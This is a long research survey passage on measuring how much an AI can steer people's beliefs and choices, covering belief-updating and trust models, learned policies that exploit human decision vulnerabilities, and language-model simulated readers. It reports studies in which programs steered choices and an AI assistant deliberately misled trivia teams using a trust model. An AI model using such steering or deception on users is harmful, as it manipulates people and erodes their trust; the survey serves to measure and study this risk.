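They tested the value of short histories on US avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, with price as the action and demand as the outcome. When they adjusted for demand in one earlier period, the data contained every combination of price level and past demand that they needed. When they adjusted for nine periods, about 26% of the data came from demand histories that never occurred together with a high price. Adjusting for less history improved overlap, but without an experiment to compare against, the test couldn't show whether the estimated effect of price was correct.

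Conversations with a chatbot meet these conditions less well than weekly sales do. A chatbot may respond to something the user wrote months ago, so the latest exchange doesn't contain everything that affects its next message. The equations also add the effect of a message to the effect of the user's current state, so in the model a message moves everyone equally, whatever they already think. This is doubtful given the results by initial opinion in Hackenburg and colleagues. And a news event that for weeks influences both what people ask and how they vote isn't the independent shock that the model assumes.

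A company that runs a chatbot can avoid these assumptions by randomizing a small share of its messages. If it has a million users and randomly assigns 4% of them to one of two versions, each version gets 20,000 people. That is enough to measure an effect to within about a percentage point, provided the company can also observe the outcome.

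## Fitting behavioral models of belief, trust and choice

Trials can cover only a few of the messages a chatbot could send. An analyst can fill in the rest of the response table with a *behavioral model*, a formula whose *parameters* the analyst adjusts to fit the data as closely as possible. The estimates for untested messages and histories depend on the shape of the formula, so two models can give the same predictions for every completed trial and still imply different capacities.

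### Updating beliefs in log-odds

Suppose a reader believes a claim with probability p. The odds are p/(1 − p), and their natural logarithm is the *log-odds*, or logit(p). In this form Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, is an addition:

logit(p′) = logit(p) + ln[P(m | true) / P(m | false)].

Here m is the message and p′ is the revised belief. If an AI endorses 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, its endorsement adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41, to the reader's log-odds, which raises a 50% belief to 60%.

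Real people deviate from this rule, so researchers often fit a version that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

logit(p′) = α · logit(p) + β · ln[P(m | true) / P(m | false)].

Setting α and β to 1 gives Bayes' rule. If β is below 1, the reader underreacts to messages, and if α is below 1, existing beliefs drift toward 50%. Researchers can fit Grether's rule with an ordinary regression on beliefs measured before and after messages of known reliability. A stated belief of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so *Fooling Yourself* (2026) replaced 0 with 0.01 and 1 with 0.99. Its regression rejected Bayes' rule, because people's beliefs shrank toward 50% and people overreacted to informative signals. Researchers also use Grether's rule inside language-model simulations, as in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026).

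In a log-odds model, a message moves undecided readers much more than confident ones. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a reader's probability from 50% to 62%, but from 5% to only 8%. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to estimate from photographs of faces the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimates. Contrary to this model, the largest revisions across 60,252 pairs of estimates came from people who had been nearly certain and whom the AI contradicted. People near 50% revised less, and confident people hardly moved when the AI agreed with them. The pattern was the same whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was.

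Two other rules fit these averages better than the generalized Bayes rule did. In one of them, inertial updating, readers ignore a recommendation that they already agree with strongly enough, and otherwise move part of the way toward agreeing. After "more likely over 21", the rule is

p′ = p + w · max(0, c − p),

where c is the belief at which readers stop moving and w is the share of the distance they cover. In the pooled data, upward revisions stopped at about 0.62 and downward ones at about 0.31. With those thresholds and an illustrative w of 0.3, a reader who starts at 5% ends at 22% or 5%, depending on the recommendation. A reader who starts at 50% ends at 54% or 44%. The AI therefore has more influence over the confident reader, whereas a log-odds model would give it more over the undecided one.

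Neither rule fits everyone. Fewer than half of the participants individually met the criteria for a stopping point. Kovach and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists in which a log-odds rule fit better than several alternatives and the radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight.

### Averaging opinions

When opinions are positions on a scale, a common assumption is that people average their own view with the views they hear. The DeGroot model, as *Countering Election Sway* (2025) presents it, is

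x(k+1) = W x(k),

where x(k) lists everyone's opinions at step k, and each row of W contains the weights that one person gives to everyone, adding up to 1. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds an attachment to a starting view. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) gives it as

x(k+1) = ΛW x(k) + (I − Λ)u,

where u lists the starting views, I is the identity matrix and Λ contains each person's susceptibility λ, from 0 for someone who never moves to 1 for someone with no attachment. For one reader and an AI that always argues for position m, this becomes

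x′ = λ[(1 − w)x + w·m] + (1 − λ)u.

Suppose a reader starts at 0 and the AI argues for 100. A DeGroot reader (λ = 1) who gives the AI a weight of 0.1 moves to 10 after one message. A Friedkin-Johnsen reader with λ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.2 also moves to 10. After ten messages, the DeGroot reader is at 65 and still moving toward 100, while the Friedkin-Johnsen reader has settled at about 17. If the AI then stops writing, the DeGroot reader stays at 65, while the Friedkin-Johnsen reader loses half of the remaining shift at every step. A trial with one message and one follow-up question can't distinguish these readers, so fitting λ requires panel data.

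The tutorial reports that experiments have validated the Friedkin-Johnsen model in small and medium-sized groups, and *Countering Election Sway* cites a claim that no other opinion model has been tested on people so consistently. However, the weights that people give each other may not carry over to a chatbot.

Neither equation includes any randomness, so the analyst must add some before using it to calculate capacity. Otherwise, two messages whose effects on a reader differed by a thousandth of a point would always lead to different opinions, and the choice between them would count as a full bit. If real ratings scatter around the model's predictions with a standard deviation of 25 points, two messages whose effects differ by 10 points are 0.4 standard deviations apart. By the formula for ratings, the choice between them carries about 0.029 bit.

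### Trust that depends on the adviser's record

A reader's response to a recommendation also depends on how good the earlier ones were. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. We can think of these as success points s and failure points f. Predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

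trust = s / (s + f).

Each success by the adviser adds w_s to s, and each failure adds w_f to f. Suppose a person starts with s and f both at 50, and that w_s is 20 and w_f is 50. Trust, which is s / (s + f), starts at 0.50. The first piece of advice raises trust to 0.58 if the advice is good or lowers it to 0.33 if the advice is bad. As s and f grow, each new experience changes trust less. If the adviser is right with probability r, trust settles at r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f). For this person, trust in an adviser that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.78.

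Fitting the model requires the adviser's track record and repeated trust ratings. Guo and Yang used data from 39 people who worked with simulated drones to spot threats over 100 rounds and rated their trust after each round. To predict one person's ratings, they started with the parameters of the other 38 and adjusted them to fit that person's own ratings. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found three types of people, whom they called Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) likewise sorted participants into three types.

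Converting a trust level into a response probability requires a further assumption. One option is to assume that trust is the probability that a reader follows a recommendation between two options, and that the reader otherwise picks at random. With the person above, the AI would then have a capacity of 0.26 bit after one success but only 0.08 bit after one failure. In a model like this, an AI can increase its later influence by giving good advice first, so a capacity calculated over a long series of messages can include the value of building trust.

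*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found evidence for the link between trust and behavior. In the experiment, 240 people decided whether to accept an AI's output in grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main influence on those decisions. People updated these beliefs at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. The beliefs also carried over between tasks. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. A model of how readers respond to an AI's political messages may therefore need to include their experience with the AI on unrelated tasks, such as grammar checking.

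### From preferences to choices

Economists and psychologists often use the *softmax* rule to turn preferences into choice probabilities. With two options it is

P(A) = e^(V_A/τ) / (e^(V_A/τ) + e^(V_B/τ)),

where V_A and V_B are the values of the options to the reader. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. As τ approaches zero the reader always picks the better option, and as τ grows the choice approaches a coin toss. Doubling both values and the temperature changes nothing, so choices alone reveal only the ratios V/τ.

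Let a be a diner's existing preference for restaurant A, already divided by τ, and let b be the boost that a recommendation gives the restaurant it names. Then

P(A | AI recommends A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a+b))

P(A | AI recommends B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)).

The data consist of choices by diners who received randomly assigned recommendations, and the analyst picks the a and b that make those choices most probable. Suppose the fit gives b = 0.4. The rule then fills in the response table for any diner whose preference a is known:

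| Diner | Chooses A after "A" | Chooses A after "B" | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference (a = 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.028 |
| Strong preference for A (a = 2) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.012 |

The last column assumes an even split between the two recommendations, which gives very nearly the capacity. A short formula gives nearly the same numbers. The slope of the softmax curve is p(1 − p), so the gap between the two probabilities is about 2b·p(1 − p). Putting that gap into the formula for yes-or-no outcomes gives

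I ≈ b² p(1 − p) / (2 ln 2) bits.

Influence is greatest over readers who have no preference, as in the log-odds model. The formula squares b, which magnifies any error in its estimate. If the data are compatible with any b from 0.3 to 0.5, the capacity for a diner with no preference could be from 0.016 to 0.044 bit.

### Networks trained on sequences of choices

The models so far each assume a particular way of learning or deciding. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, argued that such assumptions can make a model miss patterns in behavior, and proposed recurrent neural networks instead. A basic recurrent network keeps a list of numbers z that summarizes the person's history, and updates it after every step:

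z_t = φ(W_x x_t + W_z z_(t−1) + c)

P(next choice) = softmax(U z_t).

The input x_t describes the latest choice and its result, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and training determines W_x, W_z, U and c. The network assumes little about how people learn beyond a limited summary of the past being enough to predict the next choice, so it needs many sequences of choices for training.

*Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2022) trained a more elaborate version, with only two layers of five units, on 8,257 sequences from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. The network's mean squared error on sequences left out of training was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a standard time-series model and 0.75 for a logistic regression with hand-chosen features.

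A capacity calculation concerns the messages that move people the most. These may be unlike anything in the training data, so accurate predictions of ordinary behavior are not enough.

### A steering policy tested on people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports the clearest test of whether a learned model of people can replace real people when a program searches for ways to influence them. The program used rewards instead of text, but like a persuasive chatbot, it had to choose inputs that would change what a person did next.

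*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the task. A participant chooses 100 times between two squares and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. The program is designed to get the participant to pick one square, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, it decides which squares will carry a reward, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it can't favor the target by giving it more rewards.

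Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a recurrent network on the choices of 484 people who had done the task without a steering program. They then froze the network and used it as a simulated participant. The program learned a *policy* by trial and error over many simulated sessions. This policy was a rule for placing rewards based on the network's summary of the history so far. They then tried the policy on 157 new people. After each choice a person made, the network updated its summary, which the policy used to place rewards for the next choice.

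In simulations, the policy typically rewarded the target early, until the participant favored it. It then placed the other square's rewards on trials where the participant was unlikely to choose that square, so most of those rewards went unclaimed. The network picked the target on 76.4% of trials and the new people picked it on 70%, compared with a baseline of 50%.

To convert these results to bits, suppose a coin toss decides which square is the target, and the policy works equally well for either one. A single trial is then a symmetric channel like the restaurant table, and if a participant picks the target with probability q, its capacity is 1 − h(q):

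- For the network, 1 − h(0.764) = 0.212 bit.
- For the people, 1 − h(0.70) = 0.119 bit.

The network overstated the policy's effect on choices by about a third (26.4 points above the baseline instead of 20), which made the predicted bits 78% too high. These figures are for one trial, and multiplying them by 100 would be a mistake, because a whole session can't reveal more than the 1 bit the coin toss contains. The 70% is an average over people. Because 1 − h(q) curves upward, an observer who knew each person's rate would learn at least 0.119 bit per trial on average.

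Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those in the test. They also warn that a policy can push the network into situations missing from its training data, where it predicts poorly. They kept their networks small to limit this problem. Some of the gap may come from the search, since a policy trained against a model can exploit the model's mistakes.

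They ran two further experiments. In one, people pressed a key for most shapes and held back for a few, and a program that rearranged the order of the shapes raised average errors from 9.5 to 11.7. In the other, people decided how much money to entrust to the program, which then decided how much to return. One policy learned to maximize the program's earnings, and it repaid generously at first, then cut repayments sharply. Another learned to equalize the two sides' earnings. Both moved results toward their goals, though they did slightly worse with people than with the network.

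A policy built on the wrong model can lose almost all of its effect. The researchers also trained a network on artificial participants that used *Q-learning*, a simple rule that keeps an estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the higher one. They then tried each policy on the other network:

| Policy trained on | Tested on | Target chosen | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of human choices | Same network | 76.4% | 0.212 |
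| Network of human choices | People | 70% | 0.119 |
| Network of human choices | Network of Q-learners | 55.2% | 0.008 |
| Network of Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% | 0.164 |
| Network of Q-learners | Network of human choices | 58.1% | 0.019 |

An analyst who believed people were Q-learners would have predicted 0.164 bit. If the network model of human choices is roughly accurate, the policy would have achieved about a ninth of that.

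Like the effect of any tested action, the 70% is only a lower bound on what a policy could achieve. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, reached 69.8% on the same task without fitting a model. Their program was based on the idea that people like regularity. It rewarded the target at predictable, slowly lengthening intervals and broke the pattern whenever a participant tried the other square. It beat every other entry in an international competition. However, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) found that the most successful designs in the competition were based on quantitative models. According to Technion UK (2025), the best of these used a cognitive model called CATIE. The two accounts may cover different parts of the competition, which had separate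 tracks for fixed schedules and for programs that adapted to participants.

### Two trust models in human teams

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) compared a simple model of trust with a flexible one. They asked 25 teams of three students to answer trivia questions with an AI assistant and to divide points according to how much they trusted each answer. In the later rounds, the assistant used a model of how trust would change to try to lower the team's score. The model was an extension of Guo and Yang's Beta equation for some teams and a neural network fitted to data from teams for others.

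The assistant that used the network lowered scores significantly (p < 0.01), while the one that used the Beta model did not (p = 0.12). The difference between the two was also significant (p < 0.05). The Beta model had also predicted how teams divided their points less accurately than a rule that gave everyone an equal share.

This suggests that a better model of people can give an AI more influence over them, but the trust model may not explain the whole difference. The two assistants also planned differently and had somewhat different objectives. Only 12 teams had the assistant with the Beta model, so it may have had an effect too small to detect. Both models depended on teams learning the correct answer after every round, which rarely happens when a chatbot gives political or personal advice.

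### Choosing between simple and flexible models

The network did better in the team study, but flexible models can predict poorly for groups they weren't fitted to, which matters for estimating capacity. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested this for models of risky choice in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They fitted each model to some groups of people, used it to predict how much another group valued lotteries, and divided its error by the lowest error of any model fitted directly to that group. From the 5th to the 95th percentile, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for a standard economic model of risk, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method. When training and testing used the same group, however, the flexible methods were slightly better in most cases.

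The cause was mostly a change in the lotteries, not in the people. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had evaluated the same lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) also concludes that economic models have the advantage when the task requires extrapolation, but adds that more studies are needed to establish how widely this holds. If it holds for persuasion, a flexible model trained on responses to ordinary advertisements might predict new readers' responses to those advertisements well but fail on the unusual messages that an AI finds by searching for the strongest effect.

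A simple formula can fail there too, but its failures are easier to trace. The DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen readers responded identically to one message and differed after ten only because the Friedkin-Johnsen model assumes that people stay attached to their starting views. An analyst can see that assumption in the equation and design a trial to check it. A recurrent network has no such explicit assumption, so it is harder to tell why it makes a particular prediction for the tenth message.

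Choosing a model is harder when people are responding to text, because someone has to decide which features of a message a simple formula should include. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (Chen, Chirra et al., 2024) used data from 297 people who judged whether emails were phishing attempts. Its simple model assumed that people recall earlier emails, and used a softmax to give more weight to recent and similar ones. A language model trained on the participants' past judgments imitated individuals best but was also the hardest to interpret. A smaller network offered a compromise, since it showed how much each remembered email contributed.

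Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, replaced individual parts of an interpretable learning model with neural networks to find out which parts were too rigid. They found that people's choices depended on richer memories of past rewards than the running estimates used in popular learning models. *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* used an algorithm to search for the learning equation, and the resulting equation predicted choices better than traditional models in eight of nine published datasets.

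New data can also reduce the need to extrapolate. Dezfouli and colleagues propose testing a policy on people, retraining the network on their responses and training a new policy, repeating these steps until the results match the goal. They expect this to converge in many cases but have not proved it. An analyst measuring influence could use each round to collect responses to the kind of message that determines the capacity. Ordinary records of behavior may not include such responses.

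## Using language models as stand-ins for people

A *simulated reader* is a language model that researchers prompt or train to answer as a person would. It takes the message itself as input, so an analyst can simulate a person's response to any text the AI might send without choosing which features of the text matter. It helps with estimating capacity only if its answers vary across messages the way people's answers do.

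### Four ways to build a simulated reader

The simplest method is a *persona prompt*, which contains a short description of a person, the message, and a question about how that person would respond. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gave models a real participant's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with a topic and initial opinion, followed by three comments from Reddit. Each model then predicted the participant's new opinion on a five-point scale.

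A *digital twin* is a simulated reader given detailed data about one real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other subjects. They put each person's full set of answers, about 128,000 characters, into the model's prompt, so a new twin needed no training.

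*Fine-tuning* trains a model further on records of what people did in experiments. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies the model had never seen, fine-tuning improved the match with the distribution of human responses by 36%. Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama, and got worse results than with GPT-4.1, possibly because of limitations in Llama or because their questions were formatted differently from Centaur's training data.

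A *hybrid* combines a language model with an explicit rule for updating beliefs. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) represent the reader as a *Bayesian network*, which assigns a probability to every combination of a few related beliefs. If the claim under discussion is that social media are making people stupid, a related belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each message into separate arguments and scores how relevant each argument is to each belief, whether it counts for or against that belief, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority. A fixed rule then updates the probabilities, and a language model writes the reader's reply.

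In the update rule, f is the force of an argument on a belief, which combines its relevance with how well its style suits this reader. The support score s runs from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favor), and u = 2(s − 0.5). The rule multiplies the probability of every combination in which the belief is true by

1 + f·u, if u is positive, or

1 / (1 + f·|u|), if u is negative,

and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

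Suppose a reader gives the belief about attention spans a probability of 50%. The reader would give the claim about social media 80% if that belief were true and 30% if it were false, so its overall probability is 55%. An argument with f = 0.5 and s = 0.9 multiplies the odds of the attention belief by 1.4 and raises its probability to 58%. The probability of the claim about social media then rises to 59%, even though the argument never mentioned it.

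Moore and colleagues built 27 such networks, using language models to choose the related beliefs and set the probabilities connecting them. The structure makes the reader's beliefs visible and consistent, but doesn't ensure that they resemble anyone's real beliefs.

Another kind of hybrid puts the updating rule into the prompt. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* found that large models could follow rules such as Grether's when judging evidence from historical criminal trials, while small models often could not. Training small models to follow the rules reduced their errors by 26.5% on parameter values not used in training. The errors were measured against the equation, so the result shows that an analyst can control how a simulated reader updates, but not that the reader updates as people do. Without instructions about updating, large models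 stayed fairly close to Bayes' rule. If people responded to persuasive messages at half the Bayesian rate, as Biswas and colleagues found for beliefs about an AI's accuracy, a Bayesian simulated reader would roughly double the estimate of a small effect and make the estimated capacity about four times too high.

### From samples to probabilities

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because software picks each word at random, using probabilities that the model supplies. To fill in one row of the response table, an analyst runs the prompt with that row's message many times and counts the answers. If the answer is restaurant A in 600 of 1,000 runs where the AI recommends it, the estimated probability is 0.6, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. More runs reduce this error, but they bring the estimate closer to the model's probability, which may be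 far from the human one.

The result also depends on a *temperature* setting, which works like the temperature in the softmax rule. Suppose the answer is a single word and the simulated reader follows either recommendation 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. The capacity is then 0.029 bit. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so the simulated reader follows the recommendation 69% of the time and the capacity rises to 0.11 bit. At a temperature of zero, the simulated reader always gives the more probable answer and the capacity is 1 bit.

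The best temperature for predicting what a person will say may therefore be a bad one for measuring capacity. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a temperature of 0 gave the highest correlation between twins and people. Pohl and colleagues tried temperatures of 0 and 2 with three models. Neither clearly affected whether the simulations were biased on average, though two of the models sometimes produced nonsense at high temperatures.

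Even with the right average probabilities, the spread across samples need not match the spread across people. Consider two populations of diners:

| Population | Chooses A after "A" | Chooses A after "B" | Bits if the AI can't tell diners apart | Bits if it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the recommendation 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| One-fifth always follow it, two-fifths always choose A, two-fifths always choose B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.029 | 0.200 |

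A thousand runs of a generic prompt would give the same 0.6 and 0.4 for both populations, but an AI that knows its readers has about seven times as much capacity over the second. Giving the model a thousand different personas solves this problem only if the personas differ from each other as real people do. Repeated runs with one persona also don't show how consistent the real person is, because a model that can't predict from the description whether someone takes advice might split its answers 60/40 even if that person always takes it.

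Moore and colleagues found large differences between real readers. They asked people how strongly they believed a claim after each message from GPT-5, then used a clustering method to sort 84 people into two groups. In one group (44 people), belief moved toward the AI's side by an average of 4 points out of 100. In the other (40 people), it moved by 44 points. The average across both groups therefore describes many people badly, though this doesn't prove that there are two distinct types of reader, because the method would have produced two groups from any data.

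Simulated users of chatbots also cover too little of the variety in real behavior. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took the goals of real users from conversations about coding and writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. They sorted the conversations into 500 clusters by how the user behaved, then measured how differently two sets of conversations were spread across the clusters, with zero meaning identically. Two sets of real coding conversations scored 0.03, while the closest simulator scored 0.25 when compared with real conversations. The gap was larger for writing. Most simulators behaved much like one another, so switching to another model may add little variety. Combining two that behaved differently brought the mix closer to real users.

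### Predicting the results of experiments

The strongest evidence for simulated readers is that they can predict the results of experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to simulate people's responses to each version of the materials, then used the differences in average response between versions as predicted effects. These predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the published results is unlikely to explain all of this accuracy.

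This is encouraging for capacity estimates, which depend on the difference between the responses to two messages. But a correlation shows only that a model can tell large effects from small ones and positive from negative. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, the correlation would still be perfect, but the estimated number of bits would be four times too high. Peng and colleagues report that earlier research found that language models overestimate the size of experimental effects. An analyst with some human data can correct for a constant exaggeration, and *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when combining human data with model predictions improves precision.

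Newer models can also predict the size of effects. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economic studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended, and asked for the size of each effect directly, without simulating participants. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers. On the most recent 862 effects, from 21 papers, half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average of the other papers. The models' uncertainty ranges were about as reliable as stated. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were slightly too spread out. Based on the best-fitting line, multiplying them by about 0.86 would correct this, and would reduce the estimated bits by about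 a quarter.

Whether an error of 0.053 standard deviations is small depends on the size of the effect. The open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, so a forecast that missed by 0.053 would make the estimate in bits about 27% too low or 32% too high. For the covert chatbot, the same error would be larger than the effect. Forecasts this accurate could help an analyst identify strong messages, but they couldn't establish whether a weak one had any influence.

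Realistic answers are weaker evidence than correct forecasts that a language model can predict a message's effect (*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, 2026). Suppose 60% of real diners choose restaurant A after one message and 40% after another, with half of the diners seeing each. A simulator that answers 50/50 after either message gets the overall share right, but its capacity is zero because the message doesn't change its answers.

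The message can also change who the model is simulating. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) explain that telling a model that a person is 65 may also lead it to simulate a retiree, with a different income and state of health. Similarly, an advertisement for yacht insurance might lead the model to simulate a yacht owner, while one for bus passes might lead it to simulate someone without a car. The analyst would then be comparing two different readers instead of one reader's responses to two messages. Controlling the prompt doesn't prevent this, although random assignment does in a trial with people. The error could make the estimated capacity too high or too low.

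### How often and how far beliefs move

Pohl and colleagues compared real and simulated belief changes person by person. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three comments on each topic. For each person, they randomly selected one of three sets of comments per topic: mostly in favor, mostly against, or more neutral. Six models then simulated all 1,173 changes, starting from each person's real initial opinion.

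On average, five of the six models showed no statistically significant bias. Individual predictions were still off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on the five-point scale, depending on the model. Analyzing topics and sets of comments separately revealed errors that had canceled out in the average. A capacity depends on those separate results, so the absence of average bias doesn't show that a capacity estimate is right. If a simulator's predictions are 0.2 points too high after favorable comments and 0.2 points too low after unfavorable ones, its average error is zero, but the predicted gap between the two messages is 0.4 points too wide.

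The simulated readers changed their opinions more often than people did, but by less each time. How this difference affects the estimate of capacity depends on which outcome is measured. Suppose a message moves 10% of people from "disagree" to "agree", a shift of two points, but moves 20% of simulated readers from "disagree" to "neutral", a shift of one. The average shift is the same, but the simulation would show no change in how many people agree and twice the real drop in how many disagree.

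With a few exceptions, the models also gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. Peng and colleagues similarly found that their twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures. If a simulator gets the gap between two messages right but its standard deviation is only 80% of the human one, the formula for ratings overestimates the number of bits by 56%. If the gap also shrinks by 20%, the two errors cancel, and if it shrinks by more, the estimate is too low.

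In two other studies, simulated people changed their answers too much. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) simulated 341 people who had rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, seen other participants' ratings, and then had a chance to change their own. On average, the models changed their answers more than people did. The correlation between how much a person's rating changed and how far it had been from others' ratings was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, often close to 0.5. With simulated readers like these, we would probably overestimate the influence of an AI that tells readers what others believe, or that runs fake accounts to make an opinion look popular.

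*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested whether chatbots and fixed texts could encourage environmentally friendly behavior in about 1,200 people, 1,200 simulated copies of those people and 1,200 invented personas. The people's answers barely changed, while those of both simulated groups shifted significantly. The copies came closer to the human results than the invented personas did, but still overstated the effects. If these simulations were used to measure an AI's capacity to steer people, relative to a message that has no effect, the estimate would be well above the real capacity.

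Simulating several messages in a row adds a further problem. After the first message, the simulated reader's opinion is itself a prediction, so any error in it affects the starting point for the next message. Pohl and colleagues call this risk *simulation drift*, although they tested only one step. Their models did reasonably well on average only because they were given each person's real initial opinion. When the models had to guess it from the person's demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six got the distribution of initial opinions wrong and then mispredicted the final opinions too. Drift could make the estimated capacity of a long conversation too high or too low.

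### Which messages have the most effect

Capacity depends on the best available messages, so a simulator also needs to identify which messages work. Pohl and colleagues asked people to rank the comments they had read by how convincing they were. The correlation between a model's rankings and the matching person's was close to zero for all six models, between −0.04 and 0.02. If convincing comments also change opinions, using one of these models to select the strongest comment would work about as well as picking one at random. The selected messages would give a lower estimate of capacity than the best ones would. But Pohl and colleagues didn't test whether the most convincing comments caused the largest shifts.

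Moore and colleagues tested whether simulated readers respond to weak arguments. One of their programs simply repeated that a claim was true, or that it was false, at every turn. They compared its effect with that of GPT-5, which gave actual arguments. They tried both on their Bayesian-network reader and on two prompted language models, one of which also had a description of the network's beliefs in its prompt:

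| Simulated reader | Extra movement from repetition, compared with GPT-5 | Rank of repetition among six persuaders | Human-likeness score | Replay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | +0.076 | 2nd | 64.7 | 0.1454 |
| Prompt with the network's beliefs | +0.098 | 1st | 64.2 | 0.1450 |
| Bayesian network | −0.069 | 6th | 81.3 | 0.1429 |

Beliefs in this table run from 0 to 1. Repetition moved both prompted readers more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation, repetition raised a reader's belief from 3% to 92%, though GPT-5 had hardly moved the same reader. With simulated readers like these, the two messages "this is true" and "this is false" alone could appear to have a very large capacity.

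Moore and colleagues ran the repetition test only on simulators, so it doesn't show how much repetition would move people. Repetition can make a statement seem more believable, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. The Bayesian network responds little to repetition partly because of its design. A bare assertion contains little logic, emotion or authority, so it should have little force in the update rule. The prompted readers' response looks exaggerated, but without human data we can't tell by how much, or whether the network responds too little.

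The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best. In a separate comparison, Moore and colleagues tested five recent language models alongside the repeating program. The repeating program ranked first with one of the prompted readers but last with the Bayesian network. An analyst using these readers to find the best messages could therefore get different messages, as well as different capacities, depending on which reader they chose.

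The evidence that the Bayesian network is more realistic is limited. The network's score for human-likeness was close to the 80.0 that real conversations received, but the judge was another language model. The *replay error* compares the simulators with people more directly. Moore and colleagues started each simulated reader from the beliefs of a real participant, ran a conversation, and compared the result with that of another person who had started with similar beliefs. The three simulators nearly tied, and the test covered only the claim about social media.

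The error was slightly larger, at 0.1507, when the researchers used one real person's result to predict another's. This doesn't make the simulators more realistic than people, because when people vary a lot, a guess near the average tends to be closer to any one person's result than another person's result is. A simulator can therefore have a low replay error while showing too little variation, and the test doesn't show which of the three would give the most accurate estimate of capacity.

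Simulated readers can also be easier to persuade in one direction than the other. When GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote, the prompted reader with the network's beliefs went from 1% to 93%. When GPT-5 argued against the same claim, a matching reader stayed at 99%. The average difference between the two directions was 0.236 for that type of reader, 0.154 for the plain prompt and 0.077 for the Bayesian network. If people respond more evenly, the prompted readers overstate the AI's influence in one direction and understate it in the other, so the overall capacity estimate could be too high or too low.

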